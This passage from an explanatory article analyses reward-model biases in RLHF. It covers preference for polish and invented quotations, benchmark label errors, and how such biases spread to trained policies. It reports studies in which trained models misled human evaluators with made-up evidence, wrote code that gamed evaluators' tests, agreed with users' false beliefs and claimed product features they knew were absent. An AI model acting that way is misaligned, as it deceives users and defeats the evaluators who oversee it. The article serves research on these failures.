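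Hou and colleagues then asked four language models to judge the same pairs in both orders. Three were general models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B). The fourth, Skywork-Critic-70B, is a larger relative of the Skywork-Critic model in Zhang and colleagues' formatting tests. It comes from the same company as Skywork-V2-8B, but it only picks the better response and doesn't score either one. None of the judges could open the sources.

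A simple comparison of citation counts would have the same flaw as the naive method, because a language model that writes better answers may also cite more. Hou and colleagues used a mixed-effects regression to deal with this:

log-odds that A wins = sum of (coefficient × difference between A and B in a feature) + adjustments for groups

The features are the number, diversity and average age of the citations, the length of the answer, and how much of its content is missing from the other answer. The regression controls for which models wrote the answers, the subject and the type of question. For the judges, it also controls for the order in which they saw the answers.

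The table shows the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points, when its advantage on a feature rises by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Feature | People | Skywork-Critic-70B | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5* | −12.8* | −2.1* | +1.4 | −0.4 |
| More diverse citations | +1.8* | +7.0* | +7.5* | +5.2* | +6.2* |
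| Longer response | −1.2 | 0.0 | +10.1* | +11.1* | +9.4* |
| More unique content | +4.2* | +9.2* | +11.3* | +13.5* | +18.0* |

The age of the citations had no significant effect on any judge's preferences. More citations made a response less likely to win with people and much less likely to win with Skywork-Critic, the opposite of what we would expect if they simply preferred text that looks sourced.

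However, −12.8 is the effect of citation count when diversity stays the same. Hou and colleagues measure diversity by entropy, which is zero if every citation is to one source and rises as citations spread evenly over more sources. A response that cites four sources once each has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does one that cites the same four sources twice each, for eight citations in total. The −12.8 is therefore largely a penalty for citing the same sources again. Citing additional sources also lowers the score through count, but raises it through diversity.

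This may help explain why SciArena's own developers reached a different conclusion about people. *SciArena* (2025) reports a very small positive coefficient for citation count (+0.039), from an analysis that did not separate count from diversity. The developers also used a language model to check whether each citation supported the response. Supporting citations had a coefficient of +0.155, while irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154, so these voters seem to have cared whether the citations supported the response.

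Ordinary users were less discriminating, rewarding a citation almost equally whether or not it supported the claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from members of the public comparing chatbots that can search the web. The coefficient for citation count was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage on the paper's normalised scale would raise the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 55%. In a smaller sample of about 800 conversations, the coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones.

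*OmniScientist* (2025), which describes a system of AI research assistants, also reports that people voting on literature reviews strongly preferred those with more citations. The number of citations was almost decisive, and reviews that discussed a few well-chosen works often lost to reviews that cited more. Human preferences about citations therefore seem to depend on who is voting and what they are voting on, so a reward model could learn either to favor citations or to penalize them.

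All these results are correlations, as Hou and colleagues stress about their own. Skywork-Critic's effect for citation count was also much weaker than −12.8 on ResearchQA, a second set of scientific questions with 169 usable comparisons. It was −2.3 there and not statistically significant.

### Corrupted references

ResearchQA answers have numbered citations and a reference list, and sometimes the two don't match. For example, a number may have no entry in the list, which can be a sign that the language model made up the citation. An increase of one standard deviation in such mismatches lowered a response's chance of winning with human experts by 10.1 points. The effect was not significant for any of the four judges, with estimates ranging from −2.3 to +1.2 points. With only 169 pairs, these results can't rule out a small penalty from the judges, but the experts' penalty was much larger than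 any of the judges' estimates.

Hou and colleagues also corrupted references on purpose. They picked one of the two responses at random, left its text alone, and changed only its reference list. These are the drops in how often the judges preferred the altered response:

| Change to the reference list | Drop in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Future publication years | Between 5.9 and 20.1 for every judge |
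| Incorrect past years | Between 5.9 and 20.1 for every judge, and larger than for future years |
| Words of each title shuffled | Between 5.9 and 20.1 for every judge |
| Web links swapped between references | 2.0 to 4.0, significant only for Gemma and Skywork-Critic |

When a judge had originally preferred a response in both presentation orders, shuffling the titles in its reference list made the judge choose the other response in at least one order 36% to 46% of the time. This shows that the judges do not reward a reference list just for being there, because shuffling the titles would then have made no difference.

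But the judges probably weren't checking whether the references were accurate. They penalized incorrect past years 2.7 to 9.2 points more than future years, even though a paper could have come out in 1994 but not in the future. A bias against old-looking sources would produce this pattern, although the main regression found no significant effect of age. Hou and colleagues leave open how far the judges' preferences depend on whether citations are valid.

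The swapped links went almost unnoticed, and they resemble a fabricated citation more than the other changes do. Each title and link is real, but they are paired incorrectly. A reader has to click a link to find the error, which the judges could not do. Invented quotations are similar, because nothing in "No crossplay changes" looks wrong until someone searches for the statement.

The citation results are compatible with the preference for invented quotations. Repeated citations add no information to a long scientific answer, and garbled titles are visible, whereas an invented quotation in a one-line refusal looks normal and supplies the only information. A reward model that favours plausible new content, with no particular preference for sources, could produce both results. Skywork-Critic's results fit this explanation because it favoured unique content and diverse citations, but nobody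 has run the citation tests on Skywork-V2-8B or the quotation test on Skywork-Critic.

### Agreement with a mistaken user

A reward model can also favour a falsehood because the user believes it, which is called sycophancy. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) treats sycophancy and hallucination as the same formal problem, in which a language model can't distinguish approval from accuracy. But they need different tests, because in sycophancy the false content comes from the prompt.

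Fein and colleagues started with questions on which a reward model already preferred the correct answer, which was not the case for the questions about made-up events. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. With that sentence added, Skywork-V2-8B gave the highest reward to the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, and the AllenAI model did so 58% of the time.

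## What happens when a false, polished answer meets a true, plain one?

A reward model's preference for polished answers does little harm to accuracy if the model gives more weight to truth. Adding one attribute to a response shows how much the attribute raises the reward, but not whether the increase is enough for a wrong answer to outscore a right one. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench in 2024 to test this.

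Every question in RM-Bench comes with a right answer and a wrong one. How the researchers obtained the wrong answer depends on the subject:

- For 129 general questions, GPT-4o wrote the right answer and then introduced a factual error into it. Its prompt included 23 examples of such errors, one of which gives the human knee three cruciate ligaments instead of two. Human annotators checked both answers.
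- For 529 mathematics problems and 228 programming tasks, the researchers sampled GPT-4o until they had one solution that passed an automatic check and one that failed.
- For 441 safety questions, the right answer refuses a harmful request or helps with an innocent one that sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The wrong answer does the opposite.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown. The researchers had it remove the Markdown to get a detailed version in plain text, then summarise that text to get a concise version. Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per question.

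### Working through the nine comparisons

In the Schrödinger's cat example, URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored the concise correct answer 4.48, the concise wrong answer 4.47, and the wrong answer with an extra closing phrase 4.66. The extra phrase raised the score by 0.19, compared with 0.01 for correctness.

Suppose the phrase also added 0.19 to the right answer, and Markdown added another 0.10 to either one. The right answer would then score 4.48 when plain, 4.67 with the phrase, and 4.77 with the phrase and Markdown. The wrong answer would score 4.47, 4.66 and 4.76. This table shows the right answer's reward minus the wrong one's. Only the first two numbers in the top row come from published scores.

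| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | +0.01 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| **Right, detailed** | +0.20 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| **Right, Markdown** | +0.30 | +0.11 | +0.01 |

The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the number is positive. Liu and colleagues average the results in three groups:

- Easy accuracy covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer is the more elaborate one. Here it is 3 out of 3.
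- Normal accuracy covers the diagonal, where both answers have the same style. Here it is also 3 out of 3.
- Hard accuracy covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. Here it is 0 out of 3.

A reward model can average 67% over the nine cells even if it always chooses the wrong answer when that answer is more elaborate (hard pairs). It only has to choose correctly whenever the styles match (normal pairs) or the right answer is more elaborate (easy pairs). A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy in all three groups. One that ignored truth and always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

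### Scores in 2024 and 2026

These are some of the results that Liu and colleagues published, in percent:

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 | 67.0 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
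| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 | 63.5 |

The model with the best average scored 46.6% on hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. The study's abstract presents that figure as the accuracy of the best models of 2024 on hard pairs, but seven of the 20 models in the published ranking scored above 50% on them. SOLAR, a chat model, scored about 12 points higher on hard pairs than on easy ones.

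The Skywork model chose the right answer in three quarters of the pairs with matching styles, so it could often detect the error. Its score near 50% on hard pairs, where the wrong answer was more elaborate, therefore doesn't mean it was guessing. The extra reward for style roughly cancelled the extra reward for being right. On mathematics and code, the extra reward for style was clearly larger, and the model chose the right answer in only 28.4% and 30.7% of hard pairs, respectively.

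Newer reward models do better, but the improvement is uneven. *BiasReducer* reports hard accuracy by subject for five reward models:

| Reward model | General questions | Code | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 31.5 | 55.3 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 32.6 | 25.6 | 25.7 | 93.7 |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5 | 32.3 | 31.4 | 89.9 |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1 | 24.9 | 66.8 | 76.7 |
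| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 | 79.1 |

The first model is a much smaller relative of Skywork-V2-8B. It has about a fifth as many parameters as the 2024 Skywork model but beats it by more than 20 points on both mathematics and code. Its published overall score is 60.0%, but that is an average over all comparisons, and a third of the questions are about safety. Weighting each subject equally, as Liu and colleagues do, would give it 54.9%, compared with 46.6% for the 2024 model.

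The safety examples raise all these averages because a reward model can easily tell a refusal from harmful instructions without detecting a false statement. Without them, the small Skywork-V2 model averages 45.2%, so it still scores the false or faulty answer higher more often than not when that answer is more elaborate.

### Planted errors and natural errors

The factual accuracy section of *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Each question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and the reward model must give the accurate answer the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

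Skywork-V2-8B succeeds on 84.6% of the questions, compared with 69.9% for the 2024 Skywork model and 82.7% for Claude Opus 4 as a judge. If the three comparisons within each question were independent, a success rate of 84.6% would mean ranking about 95% of individual pairs correctly. So Skywork-V2-8B usually scores true answers above false ones, even though it also rewards invented details about events that never happened.

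Some of the inaccurate answers are ordinary responses in which a language model made a mistake by itself. For others, the researchers instructed the model to include subtle errors. The overall score combines the two, so it can't show whether reward models are better at detecting one kind than the other.

Reward models may well be better at detecting planted errors than natural ones. A language model prompted to make an error may write less naturally or contradict the error elsewhere in its answer, and a reward model could react to those traces without recognising the falsehood. A natural error is usually plausible to the language model that made it, and it may also be plausible to a reward model, since reward models start out as language models.

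The difference matters because a policy in training makes natural errors. If planted errors are easier to detect, tests that use them overestimate how well a reward model will penalise the policy's own mistakes. The test on made-up events also used planted details, so it may underestimate the reward for details that a policy invents.

RM-Bench provides only a weak comparison of planted and natural errors, because the planted ones are in answers to general questions and the natural ones are in mathematics and code. The 2024 Skywork model averaged 69.5% on general questions, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, as one would expect if natural errors were harder to detect. But InternLM2-7B did better on mathematics (71.4%) than on general questions (61.7%), so the subject may matter more than whether the error was planted.

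Malik and colleagues' labeling method may also make the natural errors look easier than they are. They kept a response only if two language models independently agreed on whether it was accurate, so a response would be dropped if only one model noticed its error, and could be labeled accurate if both missed it.

### Wrong answer keys

Some of the labels in these benchmarks are wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors by comparing how 114 models answered about 21,000 benchmark questions. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it relates a student's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly. Here the "students" are models:

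P(model agrees with the label) = c + (d − c) × sigmoid(a × (ability − difficulty))

In the curve, c is the level of agreement with the label for very weak models, d is the level for very strong ones, and a controls how quickly the curve moves between them. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If c is 0.5, agreement rises from 50% to 100% as models get stronger when d = 1, which is normal for a correct label, and falls from 50% to 0% when d = 0. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models tend to disagree with the label, and the question is worth rechecking.

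This flagged 874 questions. According to GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label, 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. A hard question can also produce a falling curve if strong models all make the same plausible mistake, so a flag alone doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

Land and Bikel then themselves read the 20 most suspicious of the 380 questions in RewardBench 2's factuality section and found that about half had wrong labels. In the others, the label was correct or the choice was a matter of taste. They chose these questions because they looked suspicious, so the error rate can't be applied to the whole section. Ten wrong labels out of 380 would be less than 3%, though the other questions may contain more.

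Some of the wrong labels reward exactly what a good reward model should penalise:

| Question | Answer with the "better" label | Answer with the "worse" label |
|---|---|---|
| Why can't brown rice speak correct English? (RM-Bench) | Invents a slang expression from hip-hop culture | Points out that the question makes no sense |
| What is business etiquette like in Japan? (RewardBench) | A long list, including a false claim that women are expected to lead meetings | Short and accurate |
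| How should I make dye from lichen? (RewardBench) | Attributes the colours to pigments that lichens don't contain | Matches each method to a type of fibre, without inventing any chemistry |

The label for the second question came from GPT-4, which graded the longer answer higher. The brown rice question is in the safety section of RM-Bench, where answering an innocent question counts as right and refusing as wrong. The question was innocent, so the invented answer received the better label.

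The errors are especially common among RM-Bench's hard pairs on general questions. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of these, compared with 3% of the hard mathematics pairs. On general questions, the concise right answers average only 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and some are too short to be useful. For example, the "right" answer to a question about how to make escargot is one sentence, while the "wrong" one is a complete recipe with measurements and an oven temperature, which a cook would choose even if it had a small error.

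Flaws in the benchmark therefore explain part of the low scores on these pairs, but probably not all. Suppose all the flagged labels are wrong and the small Skywork-V2 model rejected every one. Its 31.5% would then come entirely from the other 68% of the pairs, where its accuracy would be 31.5 / 68, or about 46%. Even on this generous assumption, it would choose the more elaborate wrong answer in slightly more than half of those pairs.

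On the preference benchmarks, Skywork-V2-8B agrees with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel's method detected as wrong, while other reward models agree with 38%. It may have seen some of the benchmark data in training, since its developers collected 40 million comparisons from public sources. They may also have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, or it may share the biases that produced the wrong labels. Skywork has not released the training data, so outsiders can't check.

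Agreement with wrong labels can't explain much of the model's 84.6% on factuality. If all 20 suspect labels were wrong, agreeing with 78% of them instead of 38% would add about 2 percentage points (20 / 380 × 40). But if the model had seen the benchmark's questions in training, its scores on correctly labelled questions would also be too high, by an unknown amount.

### When people chose the plainer answer

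Arena-StyleConflict, introduced in *BiasReducer* in September 2026, uses real votes from LMArena instead of artificially rewritten responses. The researchers selected English conversations with a single exchange, no code and a clear winner. From these, they kept 1,000 pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much Markdown, but the user voted for the shorter one.

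The table shows how often five reward models agreed with the user. For reference, it also gives their accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, counting every comparison equally.

| Reward model | Arena-StyleConflict (%) | RM-Bench, hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 50.7 | 58.3 |
| GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | 36.2 | 48.9 |
| GRM, Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 50.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 22.9 | 60.0 |
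| RM-Mistral-7B | 20.3 | 44.6 |

The small Skywork-V2 model scores highest of the five on RM-Bench but chose the longer response in more than three quarters of the Arena pairs. A good result on one test of style therefore doesn't guarantee one on another.

These low percentages look worse than they are because of how the researchers selected the pairs. Suppose users preferred the longer response in 60 of 100 similar pairs and the shorter one in 40. If nothing else distinguished the responses, a reward model would predict the votes best by always choosing the longer one. But the benchmark would keep only the 40 pairs where the shorter response won, so the model would score 0%. To show that a reward model prefers long responses more than people do, researchers would also need its results on the pairs where the longer response won.

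The benchmark also doesn't check whether responses are true. Some users may have chosen the shorter response because it was correct, and others because it was quicker to read. The benchmark therefore provides evidence about unwanted length and formatting, but not about falsehood.

### Fake authority and attractive formatting

JudgeBiasBench tests particular kinds of polish separately. To build it, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (*Toward robust LLM-based judges*, 2026) began with pairs of responses that people had already compared. For each kind of polish, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash remove it from the better response and add it to the worse one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then compared the edited responses. The researchers discarded pairs where it no longer agreed with the human choice.

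Their example of fake authority is an answer claiming that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 "according to the *Principles of Numeric Hierarchy* (Vol. 4)". For attractive formatting, which they call "beauty", the same false claim appears in bold under a heading that promises an analysis. Another edit adds specific details, such as numbers and technical terms. They measure the effect as

sensitivity = correct choices that become wrong after the edit / correct choices before the edit

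These are the results in percent for several reward models and one LLM judge:

| Model | Fake authority | Attractive formatting | Specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B | 3.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 6.6 | 46.8 | 18.3 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 6.3 | 35.2 | 18.9 |
| GRM, Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 50.2 | 26.8 |
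| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 3.1 | 22.1 | 1.7 |

Formatting changed far more choices than fake authority did. For Skywork-V2-8B, formatting changed about 51 of 250 correct choices, and fake authority changed about 11 of 303. The older Skywork model was more than twice as sensitive to formatting, so the newer models have improved here too.

Rewriting two responses also changes their wording, so not every changed choice is due to the polish. Across the nine kinds of edit that Zhou and colleagues tested, 288 of Skywork-V2-8B's choices went from correct to wrong and 243 from wrong to correct. A difference this small could be due to chance (p = 0.056). The 3.6% for fake authority may therefore be mostly noise. The 20.4% for formatting is harder to attribute to noise, but a count of the changes in the other direction would help to interpret it.

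A model's accuracy before the edits does not reliably predict this kind of robustness. The AllenAI model and Skywork-V2-8B were almost equally accurate on the unedited responses, choosing correctly 83.1% and 83.0% of the time. Yet across all nine kinds of edit, the AllenAI model's sensitivity was 23.3%, about twice Skywork-V2-8B's 11.4%.

### Why a high score doesn't rule out a bias

Skywork-V2-8B almost never changed its choice because of a fake authority, yet invented quotations raised its reward by more than a point on questions about made-up events. Both results can be true, because a benchmark records an error only when

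extra reward for the wrong answer's polish > the right answer's lead without it

In the pairs that Zhou and colleagues used, Skywork-V2-8B gave the better response an average lead of 9.15 points before the edits and 8.54 after them. An invented quotation that adds 1.2 points, or invented details that add 2.5, would rarely overcome a lead of that size, so the bias would affect every score but hardly lower the model's accuracy.

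The same bonus can still determine which response scores highest when the candidates are otherwise about equally good, as in best-of-N sampling. The two versions in a counterfactual pair are nearly identical, so even a small bonus determines which one scores higher, and these pairs therefore reveal biases that benchmarks miss.

The printed examples on made-up events also compare the invented quotation only with a short refusal, whereas RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 usually include a real answer to the question.

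Benchmarks also test only the features their designers thought of. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RM-Bench covers just length and Markdown. They noticed that one reward model strongly preferred bare code to code with an explanation, but their scores don't measure this. RM-Bench never varies the number of spaces between words, so a reward model could get every pair right and still prefer triple spaces.

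## Does a language model trained on these scores learn the same habits?

The training objective given earlier, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, has an exact solution. It shows how far a reward model's bias would spread to the policy if training worked perfectly. For a single prompt, the objective is

sum over all responses y of π(y) × [r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

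where π(y) is the policy's probability of writing y, π₀(y) is the reference model's probability, and r(y) is the reward. Suppose we move a tiny amount of probability from response a to response b. The objective rises if the value in square brackets is larger for b than for a. At the optimum no such move helps, so the bracket has the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

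where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. The new probability is therefore proportional to the old one times exp(reward / β). DPO's implicit reward is the same formula solved for r.

Now suppose that responses with some attribute score g points more than responses without it, other things being equal. Then

new odds = old odds × exp(g / β)

The table applies this to three of Skywork-V2-8B's preferences:

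| Behaviour | Starting rate | Reward gap | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented details | 5% (illustrative) | 2.52 | 40% | almost 100% |
| Uncited official quotation | 1.6% (measured) | 1.21 | 5% | almost 100% |
| Triple spaces | 1 in a million (illustrative) | 1.27 | 3.6 in a million | 25% |

The 1.6% starting rate is the share of sampled responses about made-up events that contained such a quotation before any rewriting. The other two starting rates only illustrate how the formula works.

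A 5% rate of invented details means odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by exp(2.52) = 12.4 gives 0.65, or a rate of 40%. The KL penalty keeps the rate from rising further. Going from 5% to 40% raises the average reward by 0.87 points and adds a KL penalty of 0.54, while inventing details every time would raise the reward by 2.39 and add a penalty of 3.00.

With a β of 1, triple spaces remain too rare for anyone to notice, but a β of 0.1 multiplies their odds by about 330,000. Values this low are common. Zhang and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and started at 0.01 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. But the effect depends only on the ratio of g to β, so the same β restrains a policy less when the reward model scores on a wider scale.

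The formula applies to each prompt separately, so the average gap alone doesn't determine how often the best policy invents details. If invented details raised the reward by 9.5 on half of the prompts and lowered it by 4.5 on the rest, the average gap would be 2.5. With β = 1 and a starting rate of 5%, the best policy would invent details almost always on the first half and almost never on the rest.

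### Habits that training never tries

The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by scoring responses the policy wrote. In one of their DPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, or 295,000 in all. If one response in a million had triple spaces, the sample would have about a 26% chance of containing any, and a single such response would affect only one of the 59,000 training pairs. Training that never sampled triple spaces could not reach the 25% optimum at β = 0.1.

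Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, because the text involved is so different from what the reference model writes. They still think the biases are worth knowing about, since it is hard to predict which will appear during training.

A policy is unlikely to arrive at triple spaces through typos and doubled words, as their search did, because those lowered the reward. It is more likely to start from an occasional double space, since extra spacing raised the reward. Invented details need no intermediate step. About 15% of the sampled responses about made-up events already claimed to have run a search, so a reward model that favours fabrication would have plenty of examples to reinforce.

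Best-of-N is more strictly limited because it can return a behaviour only if at least one of the N samples shows it. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of the model's responses, best-of-N can raise that rate to at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 samples, a rate of 5% can rise to at most 56%, and a rate of one in a million to at most 16 in a million.

### Formatting grows under best-of-N and DPO

Bold text and lists are common enough for training to find them easily. Zhang and colleagues trained four reward models. They trained the baseline on preference data after deleting every response with these formats. For the other three, they added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had bold text, lists or both.

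They then used each reward model to pick the best of N responses from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model. With all four reward models, bold text and lists became more common in the selected responses as N grew. With the reward model biased towards both formats, the share of responses with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

DPO had larger effects. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It hardly ever used bold. They trained it against the reward model biased towards both formats. In offline DPO, the policy's responses are sampled and ranked once. In iterative DPO, this happens again in each of three rounds, using responses from the latest version of the policy. All figures are percentages:

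| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MATH | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO or PPO | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 30.6 | 64.0 |

Iterative DPO and PPO amplified the formats most. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods keep sampling from the changing policy, so they exploit the reward model more efficiently. Another reason, for iterative DPO, is that the researchers replaced the reference model after every round, so the KL penalty no longer counted drift from earlier rounds. With an unchanged reward model, three rounds at β = 0.1 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.033. This is only a rough guide here, because their DPO used the best and worst response to each prompt and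 ignored the size of the gap between their scores.

Iterative DPO more than tripled the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares responses, but hardly changed its scores on mathematics and code. The policy may well have become more helpful in ways those two tests don't measure. But GPT-4 also favors bold text and lists, so some of the improvement could come from formatting.

Since the researchers planted the bias, the table can't show how much an ordinary reward model would amplify formatting. They also report results for two models that other teams trained from the same starting model, with more preference data and no planted bias. One used bold in 41.5% of responses and the other in 7.9%, compared with 0.4% for the starting model. Ordinary training can evidently amplify bold as much as the planted bias did, but the amount varies widely.

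### Wrong answers that people approve

A model that gets better at defending wrong answers is a more serious problem than one that uses more bold text, because the people checking it may not notice the change. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using about 150 hours of human evaluation.

The researchers used two tasks. In the reading task, a policy built on Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote a Python program. The researchers ran RLHF on the reading task twice, once with a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and once with a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest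 unit tests and 0 otherwise, which imitated how their evaluators checked code.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Nobody knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. These are the results:

| Setup | Change in human approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
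|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three setups, so the extra approval was mostly for wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by guessing at random.

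Fabricated detail was one reason evaluators accepted wrong answers. The reading policy made up evidence before and after RLHF, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one example, about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, the original policy defended the wrong answer with general reasoning. After RLHF, the policy produced what looked like quotations from economic studies, with figures in billions of dollars, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. In programming, the policy learned to write tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests but failed many of the official ones.

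In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the policies for actual correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less. The reward is therefore the likely cause of the original result, since reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain it.

The evaluators had little time, and both policies had only about 7 billion parameters. Evaluators with an hour would catch more errors, though a more capable policy might also make its errors harder to spot. Wang and colleagues speculate that policies become more convincing during RLHF partly because reward models prefer invented details. That guess is reasonable, but they studied a different reward model, and Wen and colleagues' examples don't show how much of the extra approval came from made-up evidence. Later studies have examined related behaviour using different tasks and measures.

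### Indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (*Machine Bullshit*, 2025) tested whether RLHF makes a model ignore information it has. They borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that aims to influence people without regard for whether it is true.

Their main test puts a language model in the role of a shopping assistant. A user wants a product with a certain feature, and the researchers control what the assistant knows about the cheapest option. It may have the feature, lack it, or have no information listed. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that aimed at immediate user satisfaction:

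| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of a positive claim rose by a factor of 20.6 when the assistant had no information and by a factor of 15.8 when it knew that the feature was absent. By the formula at the start of this section, reward gaps of about 3.0 and 2.8 would produce these increases at β = 1. Both are close to the gap of 2.52 that Skywork-V2-8B gives invented details, but the reward models and tasks are different, so the match may be a coincidence.

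The researchers also estimated the model's belief, by asking it a multiple-choice question and reading off the probability of each answer. They define

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index runs from 0, when the model's claims follow its beliefs exactly, to 1, when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model represented the truth roughly as well as before but had become less likely to report it.

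However, the index can also rise because a model needs less confidence to claim that a feature is present. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If it claims the feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13. If it lowers the threshold to 0.15, the index rises to 0.38, even though its claims still depend entirely on its beliefs. Some of the measured increase may therefore reflect a lower threshold, which would mislead shoppers just as much but isn't quite indifference to the truth.

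The effect was also much smaller outside the shopping scenarios. Claims without evidence became 55.6 points more common in those scenarios, but only 9.4 points more common in a set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant, and 4.2 points more common on political questions. Unlike many ordinary requests, the shopping test puts user satisfaction in direct conflict with honesty.

### Fabricated citations

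A made-up reference is a fabricated detail that outsiders can check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve open models on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. The models come from three families, each represented at four stages of training: a base model that has only learned to predict text, a version after SFT, a version after DPO, and the final release. The families are Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

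A third of the questions concern well-known sources, a third concern real but obscure ones, and the rest have no correct citation. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and the analysis before querying any model. A program looked up each citation in scholarly and legal databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed those the program couldn't confirm.

On the obscure questions, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The base models' rate is low partly because they rarely cite anything. OLMo 2's base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version.

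Most of the increase in fabrication came during SFT. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10.0 times as high after SFT, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times in the final release. SFT trains on example answers without a reward model, so a reward model's scores can't directly explain that increase. Training on preferences then raised the odds by a further factor of about 1.7.

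Naboulsi also varied the prompt while leaving the models unchanged:

| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

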